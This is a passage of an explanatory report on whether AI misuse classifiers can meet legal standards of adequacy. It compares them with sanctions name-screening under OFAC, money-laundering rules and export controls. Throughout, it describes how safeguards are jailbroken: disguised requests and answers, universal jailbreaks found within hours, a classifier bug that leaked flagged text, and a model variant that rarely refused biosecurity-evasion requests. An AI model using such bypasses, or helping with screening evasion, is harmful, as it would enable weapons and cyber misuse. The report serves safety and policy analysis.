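# Can probabilistic misuse classifiers meet legal standards for controlling access to dangerous capabilities?

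## What is a misuse classifier, and when does the law call a control adequate?

A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores users' requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for likely harmful use, and blocks or flags those that score above a set level. Companies that build the most capable language models use these classifiers to keep most users from getting dangerous help with weapons and cyberattacks. They leave much of the dangerous knowledge in the model because it also has legitimate uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that much of the knowledge behind a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen also serves defence and vaccine research, and that removing all of it would badly damage the model's usefulness.

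The filter is statistical, so it blocks some legitimate requests and lets some harmful ones through. Regulators know this problem from older industries, where banks screen payments against lists of sanctioned people, brokers verify who their customers are, and exporters check where their goods will end up. It reached AI developers in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, by which time Anthropic had trained an improved classifier. Whether such a safeguard can be legally adequate depends on how it fails and on what "adequate" means in the relevant body of law.

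### What happens to one request

A user might ask a model to write working attack code for a known flaw in a company's mail server. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards that a hypothetical developer might put between such a user and the answer. Anthropic describes many of the same safeguards for Fable 5.

One safeguard, refusal training, happens before a user makes any request. The developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. This changes the model's behavior but not its underlying capabilities, so, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a user may still get the answer by rewording the request, splitting it into steps or placing it in another context. A prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak.

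An input classifier scores each request before it reaches the model. If the score is too high, the classifier rejects the request and logs the incident. If the request passes and the model starts to answer, an output classifier evaluates the request and answer together, since a few lines of code can look harmless without the request that prompted them. Some output classifiers score the answer while the model is still writing it and can cut it off partway. On Fable 5, when a request triggers a classifier, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the request.

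The simplest way to build a misuse classifier is to prompt an ordinary language model to label a text as harmful or harmless. A developer can also train a separate model, which takes more work to set up but less computing to run. A third option is a "linear probe", a very simple classifier that takes as input the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Probes are fast and need little computing, but a developer generally has to retrain them for each new model.

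The remaining controls act too late to stop the answer. Developers keep logs and search them later for misuse that no single message reveals, such as a project that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces and spread over several accounts. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps sending suspicious requests first loses access for a time, then gets a warning, then a ban. In egregious cases, a human reviewer reads the record and reports the user to the authorities. A ban blocks only future requests from that account, and it does little if the user can open a new one the same afternoon, so the scheme adds identity checks.

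The developer chooses whether a high classifier score triggers a block, ends the session or puts the message in a queue for a human reviewer. That choice matters legally because a filter that only flags messages cannot prevent a prohibited act.

### Thresholds and errors

A classifier typically gives each request a score, say between 0 and 1, and blocks or flags requests that score above a threshold. The table below shows the same classifier at two thresholds on a hypothetical day with 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

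| Outcome | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful, let through (false negatives) | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless, blocked (false positives) | 100 | 600 |
| Harmless, let through | 9,800 | 9,300 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful, here 1 per cent. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, which is 80 out of 100 at the higher threshold. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, which is 80 out of 180, or 44 per cent. The base rate would probably be far lower on a general-purpose service, so the same classifier would have lower precision there.

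Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 95 per cent but blocks 500 more harmless requests, about 33 for every additional harmful one caught. Precision falls to 14 per cent, so roughly six of every seven blocked requests are harmless. Changing the threshold only trades missed harmful requests against blocked harmless ones. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a classifier that separates the two groups more accurately.

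Anthropic openly sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests a safety margin. For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and accepted that users would find the refusals frustrating. The classifier it added after the June restrictions blocks the technique the Amazon researchers had reported, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

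The table doesn't account for persistent users. Someone whose request is blocked can keep rephrasing it and needs to succeed only once, so recall measured on ordinary harmful requests tends to overstate the protection against a determined user. Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets through a request that the classifier would have blocked only because of its safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The company reported no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 as of June 30, but it also wrote that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. On that view, probably no developer could meet a legal standard that required a classifier to have no false negatives.

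### Four meanings of "legally adequate"

Some laws do treat a control as adequate only if no violation occurs. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers economic sanctions, can impose civil penalties under strict liability, which is liability for a prohibited act regardless of intent, knowledge or care. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), a US person may in many cases be liable without knowing, or having reason to know, that a transaction was prohibited. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) reports that Apple agreed to pay $466,912 after its screening tool failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o.", a Slovenian software company on the sanctions list.

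A control can also be adequate in the weaker sense that it reduces the penalty after a violation. OFAC's regulations do not require a formal compliance programme, but OFAC says in its guidance that it will look favourably on companies that had an effective one at the time of the violation. Repairs made after a violation count as well. The brokerage TradeStation settled 481 apparent violations for $1,110,661, half the base penalty, partly because it had rebuilt its controls after two layers of location blocking failed to stop customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea. But OFAC (2026) counted the state of the controls during the failure against TradeStation, because the firm had gone about a year without effectively testing them.

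A third kind of law requires a reasonably designed programme and does not treat a single miss as a breach. US rules against money laundering are moving towards making this standard explicit. DLA Piper's *Treasury proposes fundamental reform of financial institutions’ AML/CFT program requirements* (2026) recounts that Congress directed in 2020 that programmes be "reasonably designed to assure and monitor compliance". In April 2026 FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau responsible for these rules, proposed adding a similar test to the programme requirements for financial institutions. Under the proposal, once a bank has properly established its programme, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank runs it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that FinCEN acknowledges no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.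 So a bank whose monitoring fits its risks would not breach its duty merely by missing one laundered payment.

This standard is not yet settled law. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) still described the agencies' rules as proposals in late October. By then the Federal Reserve had proposed a matching rule, which would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones.

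Finally, a control may be adequate just because a government allows the product to be offered. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 after the US government eased its export controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to GovCon Wire. Such approval gives other developers little guidance on what their own controls must achieve. Anthropic observed that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

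More than one of these meanings can apply to the same company. A US brokerage is liable to OFAC for each prohibited trade and is also responsible under the money-laundering rules for the quality of its monitoring programme. It can therefore violate sanctions law by missing one customer, even if its programme is sound. The value of each safeguard layer also depends on which meaning applies. Reviewing logs a week later does not prevent a strict-liability violation, but it may be good evidence of a well-run programme, and it can reveal a violation early enough for the company to report it and receive a lower penalty.

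### Matching a name and inferring a purpose

All of these standards developed around controls that look for something fairly definite. OFAC's main sanctions list contains thousands of names, and for a company like SIS it also gave an address, a registration number and a tax number. Screening software compares those entries with a firm's customers and transactions. This is difficult because spellings vary ("Habana" for Havana) and because, under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company at least half owned by sanctioned persons is off limits even if no list names it. Still, a fact settles each case: who the customer is, who owns the company, or where the user is. OFAC suggests that someone whom a bank has stopped by mistake send it a government identity document that shows the discrepancy.

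A misuse classifier has no such list to check against. It has a piece of text, and from that it must infer what the writer intends to do. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as building ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or penetration testing, the authorised probing of a system's defences;
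- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
- benign uses, such as debugging.

The request for attack code against a mail server falls under high-risk dual use. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful requests in this category differ in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A tester hired by the company and a thief who wants its mail can type the same sentence, so the wording alone cannot distinguish them. Anthropic therefore expects to block such requests from everyone until it has better ways to limit access to users it knows to be legitimate. Many of the harmless requests it blocks in this category are thus blocked because of this policy, and would still be blocked however much the classifier improved.

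The correct classification of the same text can also change over time. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to allow much of the rest, so the boundary between the two shifts whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but the same output today would rate zero on the company's draft severity scale because every scanner detects the flaw. Sanctions lists change too, but OFAC publishes each change, and a firm can look up what the list contained on a given day.

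Another difference is that the Treasury decides which names go on its list, while for now the developer largely decides which categories a misuse classifier enforces. Two parties can agree on what a model produced and still disagree about whether its safeguard failed. For example, the government imposed export controls after learning of the Amazon report. Anthropic, however, concluded that the technique had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and that many less capable models could find the same flaws.

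## How often do misuse classifiers fail?

Researchers measure a misuse classifier's failures in two ways. They run a fixed set of prompts through it and count the errors, or they ask people to attack it (red-teaming) and record how long a successful attack takes. On fixed tests in biology and cybersecurity that OpenAI published in 2026, safeguards caught between 66 and 95 per cent of harmful requests, but skilled government testers with some inside information have often got past safeguards within hours.

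### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's published work on the problem goes back to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025), which describes classifiers trained largely on text written by a language model. The researchers started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and blocked help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote examples of both allowed and blocked requests and answers. The researchers created more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known jailbreak techniques. They also included harmless queries from contractors so that the classifier would learn not to block ordinary users' requests. When the rules change, a developer can generate new examples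 and retrain the classifier.

In the first of two main tests, the team invited 405 people to attack a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and offered up to $15,000. Participants had to find one prompting strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team estimates from usage logs that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, though participants did extract some harmful information. The prototype refused requests far more often than later versions did.

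The second test was automated and used newer classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95 per cent of the jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of the training data, up from 14 per cent without them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

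The "3,000 hours" and "0.38 points" results come from different systems, so together they don't describe any classifier the team tested. The prototype that withstood the human attackers had the high refusal rate, and the version with the low refusal rate had faced only automated tests in this study.

The bounty also revealed a failure that measuring the classifier alone would not have caught. A software error made it look as if one participant had found a universal jailbreak. The system could keep sending up to 128 more tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so harmful text reached the user even though the classifier had made the right decision.

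### Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the 2025 design and rebuilt it. Their red-teamers got past the 2025 design by hiding a harmful request inside innocuous material or by having the model disguise its answer. Both kinds of attack exploited the fact that one classifier read only the question and the other only the answer.

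Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another. The wide gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces the model's performance less.

The rebuild went in steps:

1. The team replaced the separate input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer, as the model writes it, together with the question. This was harder to fool, but the safeguard now cost 50 per cent more to run.
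2. To save computing, the team put a smaller classifier in front. It read everything and passed on about a tenth of the traffic to the larger one. A flag at the first stage only triggers a second look, so the first stage can make many false positives without annoying users.
3. In the production version the first stage is a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run and escalates about 5.5 per cent of traffic. The second stage is a separately trained classifier, and the system blocks an exchange if a weighted average of the two scores is too high.

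The last combination works well because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the pair let through fewer successful attacks than either did alone. The team chose how much weight to give each one using the same data it used for scoring, which tends to make results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

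In the human tests, paid red-teamers looked for a single strategy that would work on eight weapons questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many checklist items as an unguarded model's answer. The team called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
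|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production version's rate is a little over a quarter of the 2025 design's. It is also lower than the rates of the two middle systems, but the production version had one success against their two and five, which is too few to rank the three. The team also changed the model behind the classifiers between rounds and, from the two-stage version on, the questions and the bounty terms.

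The rate per thousand queries doesn't measure the chance that a harmful request gets through, because attackers refine one idea over many attempts and can reuse or share it once it works. One success in 198,000 queries might therefore lead to any number of later successes. Time is probably a better guide to how much effort an attack takes. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. It did not get all eight questions answered with half the detail an unguarded model gives, whereas four attacks on the 2025 design did, after an average of 27 hours.

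No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage version, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists, and the production version's clean record should be treated with the same caution.

### What a 0.05 per cent refusal rate means

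The team measured the production version's refusal rate on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. They ran the classifier as a "shadow deployment", in which it scores requests in the background without blocking them. It would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries, or 500 in every million.

Some of those 500 queries may have been harmful, so the refusal rate is not quite a false-positive rate, but the two are nearly the same if harmful queries are rare. If 10 queries in a million were harmful and the classifier caught all of them, the other 490 refused queries would still have been harmless, giving a precision of 2 per cent. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many harmful queries the classifier let through that month.

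An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens or toxins. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe to flag 0.1 per cent of a public collection of general conversations, and found that it flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A working biologist would probably be refused more often than once in 2,000 queries.

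### OpenAI's recall figures and an outside check

OpenAI, by contrast, published its monitor's recall in the 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report released with the model. This monitor also has two tiers. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model reasons about whether the answer breaks the company's policy and blocks it if so. On OpenAI's own test set, the monitor caught 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6 per cent of the cyber cases.

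OpenAI built this test set to be hard. It combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in practice. Subject experts checked the examples. Recall may well be higher on blatant requests and lower against a determined attacker.

The card also gives separate figures for prompts and answers. In cybersecurity the monitor caught 74.9 per cent of cases from the prompt and 79.8 per cent from the answer. If the two checks failed independently, together they would miss only about 5 per cent of cases (0.251 × 0.202), but the overall miss rate was 19.4 per cent. Assuming that the overall figure counts a case caught at either point, checking the prompt added less than one percentage point to recall. In biology the same calculation predicts a miss rate of about 1.3 per cent,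 but the actual rate was 5.2 per cent. A developer therefore can't calculate a system's miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of its checks, because the checks tend to miss the same cases.

OpenAI reports no false-positive rate alongside these recall figures. Without one, recall is hard to interpret, since a monitor that blocked everything would have 100 per cent recall. The card includes a test of how often the underlying model refuses benign biology requests (about 1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version), but that test did not include the monitor.

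SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has measured both errors on one test set by running harmful and benign biology requests through the safeguarded versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results, which the table shows alongside OpenAI's own.

| Safeguard and tester | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests refused |
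|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 monitor, cybersecurity (OpenAI) | 80.6% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 monitor, biology (OpenAI) | 94.8% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, biology (SecureBio) | 66.2% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology (SecureBio) | 82.9% | 4.7% |

OpenAI's result for GPT-5.6 in biology was 94.8 per cent, while SecureBio's was 66.2 per cent. SecureBio counted the model's own refusals as well as blocks, including "soft" refusals in which the model replies without really answering, which should have made its figure higher. The gap most likely arose because the two organisations chose different requests and set different thresholds for harm, though they may also have tested slightly different configurations. SecureBio noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol did give varied considerably in risk. A legal standard of "90 per cent recall" would need to name the test set, since the same product could pass on one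 and fail on another.

SecureBio's two rows also show the trade-off between missing harmful requests and refusing benign ones. Astra caught 17 points more of the harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused almost five times as many of the benign ones. Some of the gain may come from a stricter boundary and some from a better ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones, but these four numbers are not enough to show how much each contributed.

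### Figures without a baseline

Other published figures look like classifier error rates but measure something else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better refusal training, which is a separate layer from the classifiers. The post also warns that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no direct link to cybersecurity, but it gives no rate. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This ratio compares only blocked activity, so it doesn't show how much harmful activity still got through.

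One of OpenAI's tests suggests how much the safeguards hinder professionals. Security teams often write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates that a flaw is real, before they spend time on a repair. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4 per cent of such tasks under standard access and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, a looser setting for defenders the company has vetted. OpenAI restricts this work on purpose, but unvetted defenders still lose the help, and their loss would barely change an average over all of ChatGPT's traffic.

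Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 also have gaps. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, puts the rate at which the system falls back to a weaker model at under 5 per cent, an upper limit that is a hundred times the refusal rate of the production classifier from January. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. Those expected to benefit included users asking about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, so harmless questions had evidently triggered a large share of the earlier fallbacks. But a drop in fallbacks does not by itself show that recall held steady. A regulator would want the number of harmful requests caught before and after the change, measured on the same test set.

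### How long a bypass takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute works with AI developers to test advanced models, and has repeatedly attacked their safeguards. According to UKTN (2025), a British technology news site, the institute reported in late 2025 that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system it tested remained vulnerable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, the institute's red-team lead credited the improvement to targeted investment by companies, for instance in separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. Getting one model to help with biological misuse took about five hours, but robustness varied widely between subjects, companies and kinds of access. The institute also says that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of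 vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

The 2026 results are much the same. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reported in May that the institute's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. When the institute tested GPT-5.6, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, according to OpenAI. Some kept working through long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. They also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact, unlike the clumsy disguises Cunningham's team had measured. OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses the institute had reported before the launch, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

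OpenAI had itself run an automated search for such attacks on GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a common type of AI processor. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of a set of security tasks under the best universal jailbreak from this search, barely below the 83.6 per cent it solves without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10 per cent of tasks, and after repairs it succeeded on none. That last result covers only this attack, which OpenAI already knew about, and the British testers kept finding others.

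Private testers have reported results more favourable to the developers. Bansal writes that an external bounty on Fable 5 ran for over 1,000 hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that gave help with exploit development, and the company then added mitigations for them.

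Several things could explain the gap between these testers' results and the government's. When testing GPT-5.6, the institute could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it saw each classifier's verdict in real time. An ordinary attacker has none of this and would presumably need longer. But access can't fully explain the gap, because OpenAI gave its private testers a similar view of the monitor. The teams also differed in skill and tools, attacked different models, and did not all define success the same way. "Six hours" and "no jailbreak in 1,000 hours" can both be accurate, and a court or regulator that heard only one of them would be misled.

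Hours of human effort may also become less useful as a measure over time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does the searching, the important measure is how many attempts the developer allows before noticing and closing the account. That number depends on monitoring and enforcement, which a test of the classifier alone does not measure. OpenAI acknowledges that no single safeguard is enough against determined or adaptive misuse.

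### Definitions of failure and changes of version

Developers count the failures that worry them most, which may not be the ones a law would cover. The definition of a high-risk vulnerability in Constitutional Classifiers++ excludes an attack that gets full answers to only five of the eight weapons questions, and one that gets all eight answered with 40 per cent of the detail an unguarded model would give. OpenAI likewise worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it expects a serious attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This approach is sensible for catastrophic misuse, but under a strict-liability rule against releasing certain information, each of those answers could be a separate violation. A company could therefore break such a rule many times while truthfully reporting no universal jailbreaks.

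Error rates also apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards, so the name of the underlying model doesn't show which safeguards a test covered. Developers can also change a classifier's threshold at any time without releasing a new model.

Test results can quickly go out of date. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test using requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models had refused such requests even with their classifiers switched off, but an early variant of Astra rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Every variant with the full production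 safeguards also refused them all, so testing only with those safeguards on would not have shown that the early variant rarely refused without its classifiers.

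## What do sanctions regulators demand of screening software?

Sanctions screening is probably the closest thing to a misuse classifier that regulators already supervise. Banks and other companies use software that scores how closely a customer's name resembles a name on a sanctions list, and they choose the score that triggers an alert. Like AI developers, they must trade off false alarms against misses, but OFAC, the US sanctions agency, applies strict liability, so each prohibited transaction that results from a miss can bring a penalty.

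### How name screening works

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks that publishes guidance on financial crime, defines screening as the comparison of one string of text with another to find similarities. One string comes from a company's records and the other from a sanctions list. Requiring an exact match would miss names with typing errors or abbreviations, so systems often use "fuzzy matching", which gives near matches a score, typically from 0 to 100.

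One common method counts the fewest single-character changes (insertions, deletions and substitutions) that turn one string into the other:

score = 100 × (1 − changes ÷ length of the longer string)

Test names from *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), show how scoring names by the number of character changes between them can fail. The listed name, "NPC International", is 17 characters long. "NVC International" represents a different company but scores 94 because only one letter differs. "N.P.C. Int'l" represents the listed company but scores 29 because it takes 12 changes to match. A system that flagged every score above 80 would stop NVC International and let the listed company through.

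Systems therefore often clean the text before comparing it, by putting it in lower case, removing punctuation and expanding abbreviations. This can turn "N.P.C. Int'l" into a perfect match. Cleaning also creates errors, since "St." can mean "street" or "saint". NVC International still scores 94 after cleaning. Other methods give more weight to the start of a name, ignore word order or compare how names sound.

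The company then sets a threshold. Allen and Hatfield treat 80 to 95 as the realistic range. OFAC's free search tool has a slider for setting the threshold. The tool uses fuzzy matching only on names and simpler character matching on the other fields (OFAC, *How does Sanctions List Search work?*, 2021).

When a score exceeds the threshold, the software usually alerts a human reviewer. *OFAC FAQ 5* tells the reviewer to identify which list produced the alert, then check whether it concerns a listed name, a sanctioned country or some other target. The reviewer can compare addresses and dates of birth or ask the customer for documents, whereas a misuse classifier usually has to decide within seconds.

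Human review takes time, though, and reviewers make mistakes. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), which draws on its assessments of more than 150 firms, describes both problems. About 44 per cent of firms said they closed name alerts within one working day on average, but over a quarter took three to five days. One retail bank's software correctly flagged a newly sanctioned person, but the bank still processed transactions before restricting the account. At a wholesale bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory escalation step and missed a link to a sanctioned ship owner.

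### How often screening fails

Research estimates that over 90 per cent of alerts are false, and for many firms the share is probably close to 100 per cent. Among the UK firms that reported screening to the FCA, 95 per cent had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98 per cent had found none among the payments they screened. These high shares probably result more from the rarity of true matches than from bad software, since most firms have few or no sanctioned customers.

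It also means that a firm can't learn from its own traffic whether its system would catch a sanctioned person. Supervisors have therefore started to run their own tests with artificial data. They feed each system exact names from the sanctions lists, then altered versions of listed names. Finland's financial supervisor (FIN-FSA), for instance, removed or replaced a letter or changed a date of birth, according to its *Thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026). The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) used a program to alter the names. Its *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) gives global benchmarks but not the scores of the 30 firms the bank tested.

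| Supervisor | Names as listed | Altered names |
|---|---|---|
| FCA, UK | 90% of alerts correct | 75% of alerts correct |
| FIN-FSA, 17 firms | 4 firms did poorly | 7 firms did well on customers, 5 on payments |
| CBUAE, global benchmark for customer names | 97.46% | 90.59% |
| CBUAE, global benchmark for payments | 96.26% | 91.82% |

The FCA describes the UK figures as the share of "alerts raised during testing" that identified the right party. Taken literally, that is precision, which leaves out names that produced no alert. But the FCA presents the figures as a measure of how well firms find sanctioned people, so it may have meant recall. The Emirati benchmarks look like recall, although the central bank doesn't define the score or say which institutions it comes from.

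Misuse classifiers compare reasonably well with these numbers. SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards caught 82.9 per cent of harmful biology requests, against screening benchmarks of 91 to 92 per cent for altered names. But the screening tests were much easier, because a program changed a few letters and nobody kept trying until a name got through, as a person attacking a chatbot would. Even so, most of the Finnish firms fell short of a good result on altered names.

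Many of the failures had little to do with the firm's threshold. The FCA found systems that skipped one-word names, or names containing digits, by default, and lowering the threshold would not catch a name the software never compared. Some long names exceeded a character limit and failed without producing an alert. Honorifics and other titles sometimes lowered a true match's score below the threshold. In Finland, eight firms' systems detected names on the national asset-freezing list poorly or not at all, though the test included only nine of those names.

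Several of the UK firms had to ask their vendor why a name had produced no alert. The FCA also found that some firms relied too heavily on vendors' assurances and did too little testing themselves. In Finland, firms that outsourced the maintenance of their systems did worse on both sets of names than firms that kept it in-house. These results are a good reason to give little weight to vendors' advertised accuracy figures until someone has tested the product with the buyer's own settings and data.

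Allen and Hatfield's study is more useful because they published their test design. They compared standard fuzzy methods with language models on 2,756 pairs of company names and addresses. Some pairs were obvious matches or non-matches, and others were close calls written with GPT-4o's help. Raising the match threshold made the fuzzy methods more precise but sharply reduced their recall. It made little difference to the language models, which mostly gave scores near 0 or 100. On average, the language models produced 92 per cent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11 per cent more true matches.

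Those gains may be smaller in a real bank. Half the pairs in the test were true matches, a far higher share than any bank sees. The test also left out people's names and drew on ten countries that use the Roman alphabet, whereas many names on OFAC's lists come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi. And the researchers compared names in pairs instead of searching a full list.

The language models were also much slower, taking about three minutes for 400 comparisons that the fuzzy methods finished in roughly seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield address this with a two-stage design similar to the one in Constitutional Classifiers++. A fast fuzzy method decides the pairs that score below 45 or above 98, and only the uncertain ones go to a language model. This cut the running time by 45 per cent with no loss of accuracy. Banks that adopt such a system will be using much the same technology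 as a misuse classifier, and OFAC's liability rules will apply to it as they do to the older software.

### What a miss can cost

OFAC's strict liability comes from the wording of its regulations. The civil penalty clause in one of them, *§ 590.701* (as reproduced on CustomsMobile), covers "any person who violates" a prohibition and does not mention intent. The section's criminal penalties, which can reach $1 million and 20 years in prison, apply only to a person who acts "willfully".

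Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions programmes, the maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of $377,700 and twice the transaction's value. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) reports that the White House budget office cancelled the usual inflation adjustment for 2026, so the 2025 figure still applies.

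OFAC rarely needs to go near the maximum, because its enforcement guidelines set a much lower starting point for most ordinary mistakes. This "base penalty" depends on two questions:

- Did the company report the violation itself? If it did, OFAC sets the base penalty at least 50 per cent lower than in a similar case without self-disclosure.
- Was the case "egregious"? OFAC gives most weight to whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and whether it knew what was happening, according to JD Supra. It also considers the harm to the sanctions programme and the kind of company involved.

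According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export and Sanctions Penalties Increased*, the base penalty is half the value of the transactions, up to a cap, if the company reported the case and OFAC does not consider it egregious. For a reported case that OFAC does consider egregious, the base penalty is half the statutory maximum. OFAC then adjusts the figure for aggravating and mitigating factors.

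An effective compliance programme can reduce the final penalty, and OFAC says in its compliance framework that it may also consider the programme when deciding whether a case is egregious. The framework has five parts: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. If a company uses software, OFAC expects the company to calibrate it to its own risks and test it routinely. Testers should be independent of the work they check and answer to senior management. If they find a weakness, the company should put a substitute control in place until it has found and fixed the cause.

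The framework is guidance, and Cleary Gottlieb's *New OFAC Guidance On Compliance Programs* (2019) notes that it prescribes no specific controls.

### Apple: one missed name and several missed chances

Apple's 2019 settlement began with a small matching error. SIS, a Slovenian software company, had sold apps through the App Store since 2008. On February 24, 2015, OFAC put SIS and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, on its list of significant foreign narcotics traffickers. Apple screened its developers against the new entries the same day, but its tool failed to match "SIS DOO" with "SIS d.o.o.". The suffix is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".

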